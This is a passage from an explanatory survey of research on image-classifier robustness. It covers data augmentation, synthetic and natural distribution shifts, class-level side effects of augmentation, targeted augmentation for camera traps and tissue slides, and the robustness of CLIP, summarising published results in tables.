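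They compared distance and error with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Brightness varies a lot between photographs, so the average change in the vectors may describe it badly.

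Part of the correlation could come from variety in general. A scheme with more operations is more likely to include a transformation close to any given corruption, and may also make the network more robust for other reasons. The results for individual operations suggest that similarity also matters. Adding solarisation greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise but hardly changed the distance to motion blur. Adding horizontal shifts had the opposite effect.

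Some of the benefit does not require the network to learn new weights. Mintun and colleagues recalculated only the batch-normalisation averages of a network trained on ordinary images, using augmented ones. The distance between the augmentations and the test corruptions still correlated strongly with error, though less so than after full training. Benz and colleagues had lowered error with a similar recalculation on the corrupted test images themselves.

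### Ten corruptions unlike ImageNet-C

If augmentations work mainly by resembling the test corruptions, a good score on ImageNet-C may not carry over to other distortions. Mintun and colleagues checked this by building a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), as follows:

1. Adapt 30 new distortions from image filters and noise generators found online, each at ten strengths, and keep the pictures recognisable to people.
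2. Sample 100,000 candidate sets of ten distortions. In each set, the average error of a network with standard augmentation must be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. For every distortion in a set, measure the distance between its average effect and that of the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, and average these distances over the set.
4. Rank the distortions by how much they contribute to the distance, repeat the process five times, and keep the top ten.

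The ten include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric waves, sparkles, several unusual kinds of noise, and a distortion like the view through rippling water. The team fixed this procedure before looking at how other augmentations performed, so they did not pick distortions to defeat a particular method.

The table gives plain average error for ResNet-50. The last two columns show how many points each method gains over standard augmentation. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image, and ANT trains on noise from an adversarially learned distribution.

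| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
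| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method beat standard augmentation on both ImageNet-C and the new corruptions, but all the gains were smaller on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept about 60% of its gain on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth. DeepAugment with AugMix kept just over half of its gain and still had the lowest error.

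The new corruptions are not simply harder, since error with standard augmentation was almost the same on both sets, as the selection required. Mintun and colleagues also tested five published models that do not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness, including a vision transformer and a network pretrained on Instagram images. Three had lower error on the new set, and the other two had error 0.1 and 1.1 points higher.

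The averages depend heavily on a few corruptions. All the methods greatly reduced error on blue noise, which is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues concede that their measure may have missed this similarity. Only AutoAugment did well on the checkerboard, possibly because its geometric operations leave empty areas in the image. Without these two corruptions, average error was 57.4% with standard augmentation, 57.3% with AutoAugment, 57.2% with Patch Gaussian and 54.3% with AugMix. Even combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave uneven results, lowering error by 31 points on single-frequency waves but by only about 2 points on one of the sparkle distortions.

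A narrow augmentation can also make performance worse. In the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Patch Gaussian raised error on chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens can produce, from 42.9% to 59.5%, while AugMix lowered it to 19.2%.

These results don't rule out general robustness. The broader methods kept more of their gains, and Mintun and colleagues think this is because a varied scheme is more likely to contain something close to a new corruption. Stylized-ImageNet fits this explanation less well because stylised images resemble none of the corruptions in either set. They suggest that Stylized-ImageNet may help mostly with high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new set.

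### How many similar augmentations are enough

Mintun and colleagues tested whether a network needs many examples of each type of distortion, which would make variety harder to provide. They used CIFAR-10-C and AugMix's transformations, without its consistency penalty. Drawing repeatedly from a fixed list of about 1,000 random transformations gave the same error as normal training, which draws about 5 million different ones.

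They then filled the list with the transformations closest to the test corruptions. About 100 of these were enough to beat ordinary AugMix, but only by around 1 percentage point. Choosing the most distant transformations lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

A developer can therefore add many kinds of augmentation without losing much accuracy on any one of them. If a scheme already includes something similar to fog, adding operations that resemble other distortions will make the fog-like images rarer, but this should reduce accuracy in fog only slightly.

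Mintun and colleagues recommend developing a method on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar set. ImageNet-C's four extra development corruptions are poorly suited to this because they resemble the 15 test corruptions. An augmentation tuned on them could improve scores on both sets without improving robustness to anything else.

### The study of 204 models

Noise, waves and sparkles are synthetic shifts, generated by a program. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to such shifts predicts robustness to natural ones. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The paper lists 78 ordinary models, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as special augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data than the standard training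 set. These counts add up to 194, which leaves ten models unexplained.

The synthetic conditions included 38 corruptions, stylised images and adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors. The natural conditions included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and frames from two video collections. For the videos, the team measured accuracy on single frames and then on the worst frame among close neighbours, which look almost the same.

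Among models with a robustness intervention or extra data, effective robustness (accuracy beyond what standard accuracy predicts) on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so a linear relationship accounts for about 6% of the variation. Several models had high effective robustness on corruptions and almost none on ImageNetV2. The correlation between effective robustness to adversarial attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

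Taori and colleagues also examined corruptions separately, because an average over many can hide useful ones. No single corruption consistently predicted natural robustness. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most for shifts between datasets, but models trained on those two distortions still had no substantial effective robustness to these shifts.

Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection of neighbouring video frames and 4.9 on the other. But ResNet-50 models trained this way were less accurate on the worst frames than the same networks without adversarial training, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points respectively. The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy from frame to frame, mostly because they were less accurate to begin with.

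Only training on larger and more varied datasets improved robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had effective robustness of 2.1 points on shifts between datasets, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23 points. Another model that used the same collection lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, rather than the predicted 8.6.

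### Renditions, blur, shopfronts and clothing

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They argued that gains on ImageNet-C do carry over to natural images, citing results on ImageNet-R and a set of real blurry photographs. Results were less favourable on two other datasets they built.

StreetView StoreFronts contains Google street photographs of business premises, sorted into 20 types of business. The training images come from the United States, Mexico and Canada, and were all taken in 2019 with a newer camera system. Each test changes only the year, the camera or the country. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50. The ordinary ImageNet photographs are from the same 200 classes as the renditions.

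| Training | ImageNet photographs | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | – | – |

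DeepAugment with AugMix lowered error on renditions by 10.7 points. Error on ordinary photographs rose slightly, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Simple speckle noise helped much less. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret this as evidence that augmentations that distort texture make networks rely less on it.

The gap between a network's error rates on renditions and on ordinary photographs can be misleading. An adversarially trained network had the smallest gap, at 43.5 percentage points, but the highest error on renditions, at 68.6%. Its gap was small because it already misclassified 25.1% of ordinary photographs.

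To test real blur, the team searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 pictures from 100 classes. Every type of measure that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these pictures, and DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error. This is good evidence that synthetic blur resembles real blur closely enough to be a useful test, but it provides little evidence about shifts that leave the picture sharp.

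Every network's error was roughly twice as high on French shopfronts as on North American ones. DeepAugment raised error in both regions. AugMix lowered it by 1.3 points in France, but also by 0.6 points in North America. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French buildings and shopfronts have noticeably different designs. No operation in these augmentations reproduces those differences. A change of camera or year raised the ordinary network's error by at most 1.4 points, so those tests left little for augmentation to improve.

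DeepFashion Remixed gave a similar result for photographs of clothing. The training images show garments at a medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back, without zoom. Eight tests each change one of these conditions. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks pictures containing a garment above pictures without it. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on images like those in training and 55.1 on average across the changed conditions. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, which left the gap between them about the same.

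Some results differed from the average. For clothes that nobody was wearing, AugMix raised the score from 50.5 to 57.3. For clothes that appeared small, AugMix left the score at 39.4 and DeepAugment lowered it to 38.3.

### Why the two studies disagree

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions do. Taori and colleagues also found substantial effective robustness, 11.2 points, when they tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R. The failures on shopfronts and clothing are consistent with their finding that most robustness interventions do not help on natural shifts.

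Mintun and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from the choice of test images, and that robustness to synthetic distortions carries over only to natural shifts that resemble those distortions. Blurry photographs resemble ImageNet-C's blurs, and renditions alter texture, as DeepAugment does. The ImageNetV2 photographs are much like the original ImageNet ones, so resistance to blur or noise helps little. ObjectNet changes the camera angle and background, which these augmentations do not imitate.

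This explanation fits the results, but Mintun and colleagues did not test it by measuring the distance between synthetic distortions and any of the natural sets. Their measure would also be hard to apply there, because it compares the same image before and after a change, and a photo of a French shopfront has no North American version to compare it with. For now, a developer has to judge the resemblance by eye and confirm it with a test on real images from the new setting.

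### Results by type of shift

In 2021, Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. They tested the methods under each of the three shifts in their framework, rather than separating synthetic shifts from natural ones. The three shifts differ in how a nuisance attribute is distributed in the training data. For the test data, they aimed to make all combinations of label and nuisance attribute equally common.

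| Nuisance attribute in training | Methods that did best overall |
|---|---|
| Correlated with the label | Learned augmentation |
| Some values rare | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Some values missing | Pretraining on ImageNet; standard ImageNet augmentation |

The learned augmentation used CycleGAN, a generative model that translates images from one group into the style of another. It can recolour a shape that is usually red in the training data, which breaks the correlation between colour and shape. The method requires every training image to be labelled with its nuisance attribute, such as colour. It helped less when some values of that attribute were rare or missing, possibly because CycleGAN had fewer examples from which to learn the translation.

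The overall ranking did not hold on every dataset. Four of the six contain rendered objects or pictures of toys and other simple objects, and pretraining did best on these when values were missing. Augmentation and DANN, which trains a network to remove information about an image's source, worked best on Camelyon17's tissue slides from an unseen hospital. Changing the type of network worked better than any augmentation on iWildCam's unseen camera locations. For both datasets, Wiles and colleagues chose settings using validation images from outside the training distribution, which a developer may not have.

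Hand-chosen augmentation helped when it imitated the change in the shifted attribute. Colour jitter was essential on two datasets of simple coloured objects but reduced accuracy on the tissue slides. AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment gave more variable results than standard ImageNet augmentation. All the hand-chosen methods did poorly when the training set was small, but pretraining and learned augmentation still helped.

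The choice of label also affected how well networks generalised. On a dataset of simple coloured shapes, networks that had to name the shape made errors on colours missing from training, but every method generalised perfectly when the task was to name the colour and some shapes were missing. Wiles and colleagues found no way to pick the best method from the dataset alone, and they recommend testing for the shift that the developer expects.

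### Leaving test-like augmentations out of training

In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) trained a second model to check whether their augmentations had helped only because they resembled the test shifts. Their task was industrial inspection, where a classifier must detect products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. The test randomly left each image unaltered, darkened it by 20 to 60%, or shrank the scene by 5 to 15%.

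Their full training recipe included brightness changes and zooming out over the same ranges, so they based their claim of robustness on another classifier, trained without either operation or related changes to contrast and tone. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

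| Classifier | Unaltered images | Mixed test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 94.9% | 94.1% | 0.8 points |
| Without test-like augmentations | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.7 points |

The overlapping augmentations raised both scores by more than 1.5 points but did not reduce the drop. Four existing detectors that compare each product with stored normal images lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points on the same test. Efe and Temizel did not isolate the reason for the difference. Their classifier started from a pretrained network, and its training still included blur, noise and compression, which may have helped.

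Leaving out the exact operations is also a weaker check than the one Mintun and colleagues propose, since a different operation can have a similar effect on the network. Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes of lighting or camera position. Their test did not simulate the sensor noise or uneven light that a dim factory would add.

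## Side effects, and transformations chosen for a known shift

An augmentation that helps under one shift can make a classifier worse on other images. Researchers have looked for such losses by grouping ImageNet's validation images by class and by what is unusual about each picture. Others have tried to avoid these losses by choosing a transformation for one known shift.

### Labelling what is unusual about an image

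Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, asked trained annotators to compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical pictures of the same class. The typical pictures were those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. The annotators ticked the differences on a list of 16 factors:

- framing: pose (including the object's place in the picture), partial view, smaller, larger
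- obstruction: blocked by an object, blocked by a person, multiple objects
- surroundings: brighter, darker, background
- appearance: colour, shape, texture, pattern, style
- subcategory, such as a minivan in a class of cars

Only one person annotated each image, and annotators ticked pose for 39,862 images and background for 35,467, often because of small differences. Idrissi and colleagues therefore kept one main factor per image, the one closest in meaning to a short description the annotator had also written. Pose was the main factor for 15,031 images, but darkness for only 123 and brightness for 45, so results for the rare factors are less certain.

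The error ratio compares a model's error rate on images with a given main factor to its error rate on all images:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1-\text{accuracy on all images}} = \frac{\text{factor's share of the errors}}{\text{factor's share of the images}}$$

If a model misclassifies 20% of all images and 30% of those with an unusual texture, its error ratio for texture is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the model does as well on those images as it does overall. One vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for texture, blocked objects and subcategory, so it misclassified about a third of the images in each of those groups.

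### The effects of stronger augmentation

To isolate the effect of augmentation, Idrissi and colleagues trained many ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same optimiser, number of passes and order of images. Within each experiment, they varied only the strength of one augmentation and the random seed.

| Augmentation made stronger | Error ratio fell | Error ratio rose |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | Pose, partial view, pattern | Subcategory |
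| Colour jitter | Colour, darkness | Pose |
| Gaussian blur | Texture, subcategory | Pose |

The gains on pose and partial views are to be expected, because crops show an object in different places and often cut part of it off. The losses are more surprising, since neither colour jitter nor blur changes an object's pose.

The measure itself may be part of the explanation. The error ratios, weighted by how common each factor is, average to 1, so when one falls, another has to rise. Suppose a network makes 100 errors, 30 of them on images with an unusual pose. If colour jitter corrects 10 errors on images with an unusual colour and changes nothing else, pose accounts for 30 of the remaining 90 errors. Its error ratio rises by a ninth, although the network handles poses as well as before. The ratios therefore show that colour jitter changed the mix of errors, not that it caused more errors on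 unusual poses.

### A comparison of 209 models

Idrissi and colleagues also compared 209 existing models, most of which Taori and colleagues had tested. Accuracy on each factor closely followed overall accuracy. Models trained on larger datasets were more accurate across the factors, but robustness interventions such as AutoAugment brought no significant improvement.

The error ratios were similar for models trained on more data, models with robustness interventions and ordinary models, so larger training sets reduced most kinds of error without removing particular weaknesses. Most models did relatively badly when the image showed an unusual subcategory or texture, or when something blocked the object. ImageNet's labels are less reliable for these images, so some of the apparent weaknesses may be labelling mistakes.

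These are ordinary validation images, so the comparison does not measure robustness to new kinds of image. For example, most of the models did well on pose, but the classifiers that Alcorn and colleagues tested failed on almost all random poses. Even an "unusual" pose in ImageNet is usually one that people choose to photograph.

### Classes that lose accuracy

Augmentation can also affect classes unequally. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several strengths of random cropping and averaged their results. As the smallest permitted crop was lowered from 100% of the image (no cropping) to the usual 8%, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

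Such losses affected a minority of classes. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, cropping failed to raise the ResNet-50's accuracy on 4.5% of classes, compared with 1.0% for a small vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small without altering the images, also affected classes unequally. It failed to raise the ResNet-50's accuracy on 30.3% of them.

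The losses can carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained a linear classifier on a 10,000-class version of iNaturalist. Accuracy on one class was 70% without cropping in pretraining and 30% with it. This is an extreme case, but a developer who chose the pretrained network with the best average accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

Balestriero and colleagues suspected that cropping preserves the label for some classes but not others, so they tested pretrained networks on cropped images. Some classes remained recognisable when the crop held only 8% of the picture, but others became harder to recognise once it held less than about half. Accuracy on the classes harmed by cropping fell just as quickly when the researchers cropped only the other classes.

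### Ambiguous labels and overlapping classes

Much of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels, as Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even when several would be correct. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with ReaL, a later set of labels that lists every plausible answer for each validation image.

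On the 50 classes that cropping harmed most, accuracy fell by 5 points with the original labels but by 1 point with ReaL. Switching to ReaL also reduced the number of classes that lost more than 4 points from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. For barn spiders, accuracy with the original labels fell from 63% to 47% as cropping became stronger, whereas accuracy with ReaL was highest at the strongest cropping.

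To explain the remaining losses, the team examined which classes the networks confused. They left out animals, whose labels are especially unreliable.

| Type of confusion | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of object | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Classes with almost the same meaning | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
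| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Most of the confusions are real mistakes, though confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" hardly is. Cropping makes these mistakes more common by creating overlap between classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but is still labelled "car". After training on many such crops, the network predicts "car" for photographs of wheels, so accuracy on the class "wheel" falls.

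This explains why exempting the harmed classes did not work. If developers stop cropping wheels, the cropped cars still teach the network to label a wheel as a car. Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes like "car" that the networks wrongly predicted more often as cropping became stronger. They reduced the cropping for up to 50 of these classes, choosing for each the setting that minimised the sum of its false positives and false negatives.

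| Cropping in training | All 1,000 classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (crops of 8% or more) | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild (crops of 60% or more) | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Reduced for 50 classes like "car" | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The class-specific remedy raised accuracy on the harmed classes by 2.4 points and lowered the overall average by only 0.1. The gain on those classes was a little under half of what mild cropping achieved. It may be slightly overstated, because the team used validation images both to choose the settings and to measure the result. On a small vision transformer, changing the cropping for just 10 classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.28% to 55.49%.

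Other augmentations also make the network confuse related classes more often. With RandAugment and colour jitter, the affected pairs often differ in colour or texture. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes another remedy framed as a two-player game, and reports that it limited how much augmentation widened the accuracy gaps between classes on five datasets.

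Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' errors class by class to see which confusions the stronger augmentation has made worse. This comparison requires no knowledge of a future shift, but it cannot prepare the classifier for one.

### Which features to randomise

Targeted augmentation starts from a known shift. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, divide the features of an image according to whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label in every domain. In the camera-trap dataset iWildCam, where each camera is a domain, the division looks like this:

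| | Helps predict the species everywhere | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between cameras | Habitat, such as savanna or forest | Background details, such as the number of trees |
| Does not vary between cameras | The animal itself | The direction the animal faces |

Habitat can help distinguish between two plausible species when the animal in a camera-trap picture is blurred, distant or half hidden. Wild elephants, for example, live in Kenya's savannas but not in Guatemala's forests. A classifier may also learn to rely on the number of trees in the picture, which is useless at a new camera.

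Suppose the training photographs come from only two cameras, one overlooking a savanna with a crooked tree, where it photographs elephants, and the other overlooking a forest with a flat rock, where it photographs jaguars. The crooked tree then predicts elephants as well as the savanna does. Photographs from other savannas would separate the two clues, but more photographs from the same two cameras would not, however many were added. Randomising the tree has a similar effect and needs no new cameras.

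Gao and colleagues compare three kinds of augmentation:

- Generic augmentation, such as flipping the picture, changes features that do not vary between domains, so the crooked tree remains a clue.
- Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between domains, which removes both the tree and the savanna.
- Targeted augmentation randomises the tree and keeps the savanna.

They analyse this in a linear regression with unlimited images from each of $D$ training domains. Let $p$ be the number of domain-dependent features, and let $K$ be the extra error on new domains, compared with the best linear model, from ignoring all of these features. The expected extra errors $E$ then satisfy

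$$E_{\text{no augmentation}} \ge K\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right) \;\text{ when } D<p, \qquad E_{\text{domain-invariant}} = K$$

With unlimited images, generic augmentation gives the same result as no augmentation, because the images already provide everything it could add. With targeted augmentation, the extra error depends on the number of predictive domain-dependent features, which may be far smaller than $p$. Once there are enough domains, this error shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log D)/D$.

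In one simulated setting, 5 domain-dependent features predict the label and 500 do not. With 200 training domains, the bounds give an extra error of at least $0.60K$ without augmentation and at most about $0.06K$ with targeted augmentation. Real images are not linear combinations of known features, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. When the simulation had few images as well as few domains, generic and domain-invariant augmentation also beat training without augmentation.

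### New backgrounds for animals and new stains for slides

On iWildCam, targeted augmentation moves animals between cameras. The training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras, and 48,021 of the photographs contain no animal. For each training photograph of an animal, the program can do the following:

1. Cut out the animal, using an outline that other networks have already drawn.
2. List the training cameras that have photographed the same species.
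3. Choose a random empty photograph from one of those cameras.
4. Paste the animal onto it and keep the label.

The list in step 2 is a proxy for habitat, since cameras that photograph the same species are usually in similar places. As a check, Gao and colleagues used approximate coordinates to paste animals only onto backgrounds from the same country, and got almost identical results.

On Camelyon17's tissue slides, the feature to randomise is the colour of the stain. Laboratories usually apply haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns much of the remaining tissue pink. The transmitted light falls exponentially as the amount of stain increases, so the program estimates the stain amounts $S$ from the logarithm of each pixel's colour $x$. It then scales and shifts the amounts at random and converts them back:

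$$S = -\log(x)\,M^{-1}, \qquad x' = \exp\big[-(\alpha S+\beta)M\big]$$

The matrix $M$ describes the colour of each stain, $\alpha$ is a random factor close to 1, and $\beta$ is a random number close to 0. For instance, if a stain lets 50% of the light through, 10% more stain lets through about 47%.

Stain colour jitter does not change the shapes of the cells. The hospitals' patients differ in how advanced their cancer is, which affects how the tumours look. These aspects of appearance vary between hospitals but help identify tumours everywhere, so a method that removed all differences between hospitals would discard useful evidence. Ordinary colour jitter, which Wiles and colleagues found harmful on these slides, can produce colours that no stain would.

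The table shows results on the domains used in training, on new cameras and on a new hospital. Macro F1, the score for iWildCam, reflects both missed animals and false identifications, and counts every species equally. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another. LISA blends images of the same class from different domains to encourage domain invariance.

| Training | iWildCam, training cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, training hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital |
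|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 94.9% | 75.3% |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 | 84.7% | 60.9% |
| LISA | 45.4 | 29.6 | 91.0% | 73.6% |
| Targeted augmentation | 50.2 | 36.5 | 96.7% | 90.5% |

Targeted augmentation beat RandAugment, the best generic method, by 3.2 points on new cameras in iWildCam and by 15.2 points at the new hospital in Camelyon17. Earlier work on iWildCam had found a linear relation between scores on the training cameras and on new ones. The generic methods improved along this line, while targeted augmentation scored above it, which indicates effective robustness. Camelyon17 has no such linear relation, but its targeted augmentation, stain jitter, beat RandAugment by only 1.8 points on the training hospitals, so a general improvement probably explains little of its advantage at the new one.

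These networks were fairly small. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, targeted augmentation raised the score on new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5 and accuracy at the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%. Even without augmentation, CLIP did better than the smaller networks with it. CLIP differs from them in size and design as well as in pretraining data, so the comparison does not show which of these differences explains its better results.

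### What the designer has to know

The designer needs to know which features differ between the training images and the new setting, and which of those will still predict the label there. They also need a way to change some of these features without affecting the others. This required outlines of the animals and a record of which camera took each picture for iWildCam, and the colours of the stains for the slides.

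Gao and colleagues tested what happens when the designer wrongly treats habitat as irrelevant. They pasted animals onto empty backgrounds from all the training cameras, including cameras that had never photographed the species. The score on new cameras was 34.7, which was lower than the selective version's 36.5 but higher than RandAugment's score and the 30.2 without augmentation. On recordings of bird calls, which the networks classified as images of sound frequencies, a similar mistake removed 4.1 points of a 10-point gain.

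Other mistakes could be more serious, such as overlooking a misleading feature or randomising one that determines the label. Habitat would mislead a classifier used on zoo animals. Gao and colleagues accept this risk because they expect camera traps to photograph wild animals where they normally live.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*ForAug* (2025) applies a similar idea to ImageNet by placing objects in controlled combinations with backgrounds. Across ten models and five sets of other augmentations, it consistently improved accuracy when the other augmentation was weak or moderate. It also generally improved robustness to distribution shifts. *D-GAP* (2025) uses gradients to guide changes to an image's pixels and frequencies, with the aim of reducing the need for expert knowledge. Its tests include iWildCam and Camelyon17.

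Recent work on tissue slides has concentrated on choosing realistic stain changes. *FedStain* (2026) points out that existing methods mostly vary simple statistics such as the mean and variance of the colours, whereas real stains vary asymmetrically and include more extreme cases. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026) estimates a realistic range of stains from several medical centres' slides, then trains the classifier on the hardest variations within it. The classifier should then work at any centre whose stain falls within that range, but the method offers no assurance for stains outside it.

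Hospitals also differ in more than stain. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tested stain normalisation, which recolours slides to a common standard instead of varying their colours, on three large models pretrained on tissue slides. Normalisation improved accuracy in only some of the out-of-distribution tests. In one, it changed one model's accuracy by 13 points and another's by 12 points in the opposite direction.

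Normalisation can also damage the shapes that identify a tumour. *SemaNorm* (Chattoraj, Pratiher et al., 2026) therefore penalises changes to the cell nuclei and to the features that a pretrained pathology model extracts. The paper reports out-of-distribution accuracy 5.9% higher than with the strongest competing normalisation method and 13.5% higher than with no normalisation.

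## Source, size and diversity of pretraining data

Targeted augmentation requires the developer to know which feature will change. When the developer does not know, the usual defence is to pretrain on a large and varied image dataset. CLIP provided the first strong evidence that this could work on natural shifts, and researchers have since tried to find out which property of its training data made it robust.

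### CLIP's results in 2021

OpenAI's post introducing CLIP reports that zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training images, and closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. The table compares the best CLIP model of 2021 with ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50 that matches CLIP's accuracy on the standard test.

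| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 points |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 points |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 points |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 points |

CLIP and ResNet-101 have the same standard accuracy, so the usual linear trend predicts about the same shifted accuracy for each. ResNet-101 is an ordinary ImageNet model, so the last column roughly measures CLIP's effective robustness. The ImageNet-A figure overstates CLIP's advantage because that set consists of pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified. The gain is smallest on ImageNetV2, whose photographs are most like ImageNet's.

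Effective robustness also depends partly on the reference distribution, which is normally ImageNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites an experiment that instead used YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr photographs. No model in that experiment, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. CLIP's much higher accuracy on sketches and renditions does not depend on the choice of reference, but it is not evidence of robustness to every shift.

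### Separating the captions from the images

CLIP differed from ordinary ImageNet models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, captions in training, written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to tell matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones.

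To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, and an older release of the dataset lists their web addresses. The researchers used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training images, a little over a third of the usual training set. In the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, the text includes the class name for 94% of the images.

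They then trained one ResNet-50 on these images with the captions and CLIP's contrastive loss, and another with class labels and an ordinary classification loss. The caption-trained network reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7%. On most of the natural shifts, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

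This comparison changed both the captions and the loss, so Fang and colleagues also tested contrastive losses separately. Networks pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn from altered copies of images without text, had little or no effective robustness.

A further experiment kept CLIP's kind of training data and removed most of the language:

1. Pretrain a vision transformer on the images in YFCC-15M with SimCLR, which uses no captions.
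2. Search the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, and keep the 1.7 million images that match exactly one class.
3. Fine-tune the network on those images, with the matched class names as ordinary labels.

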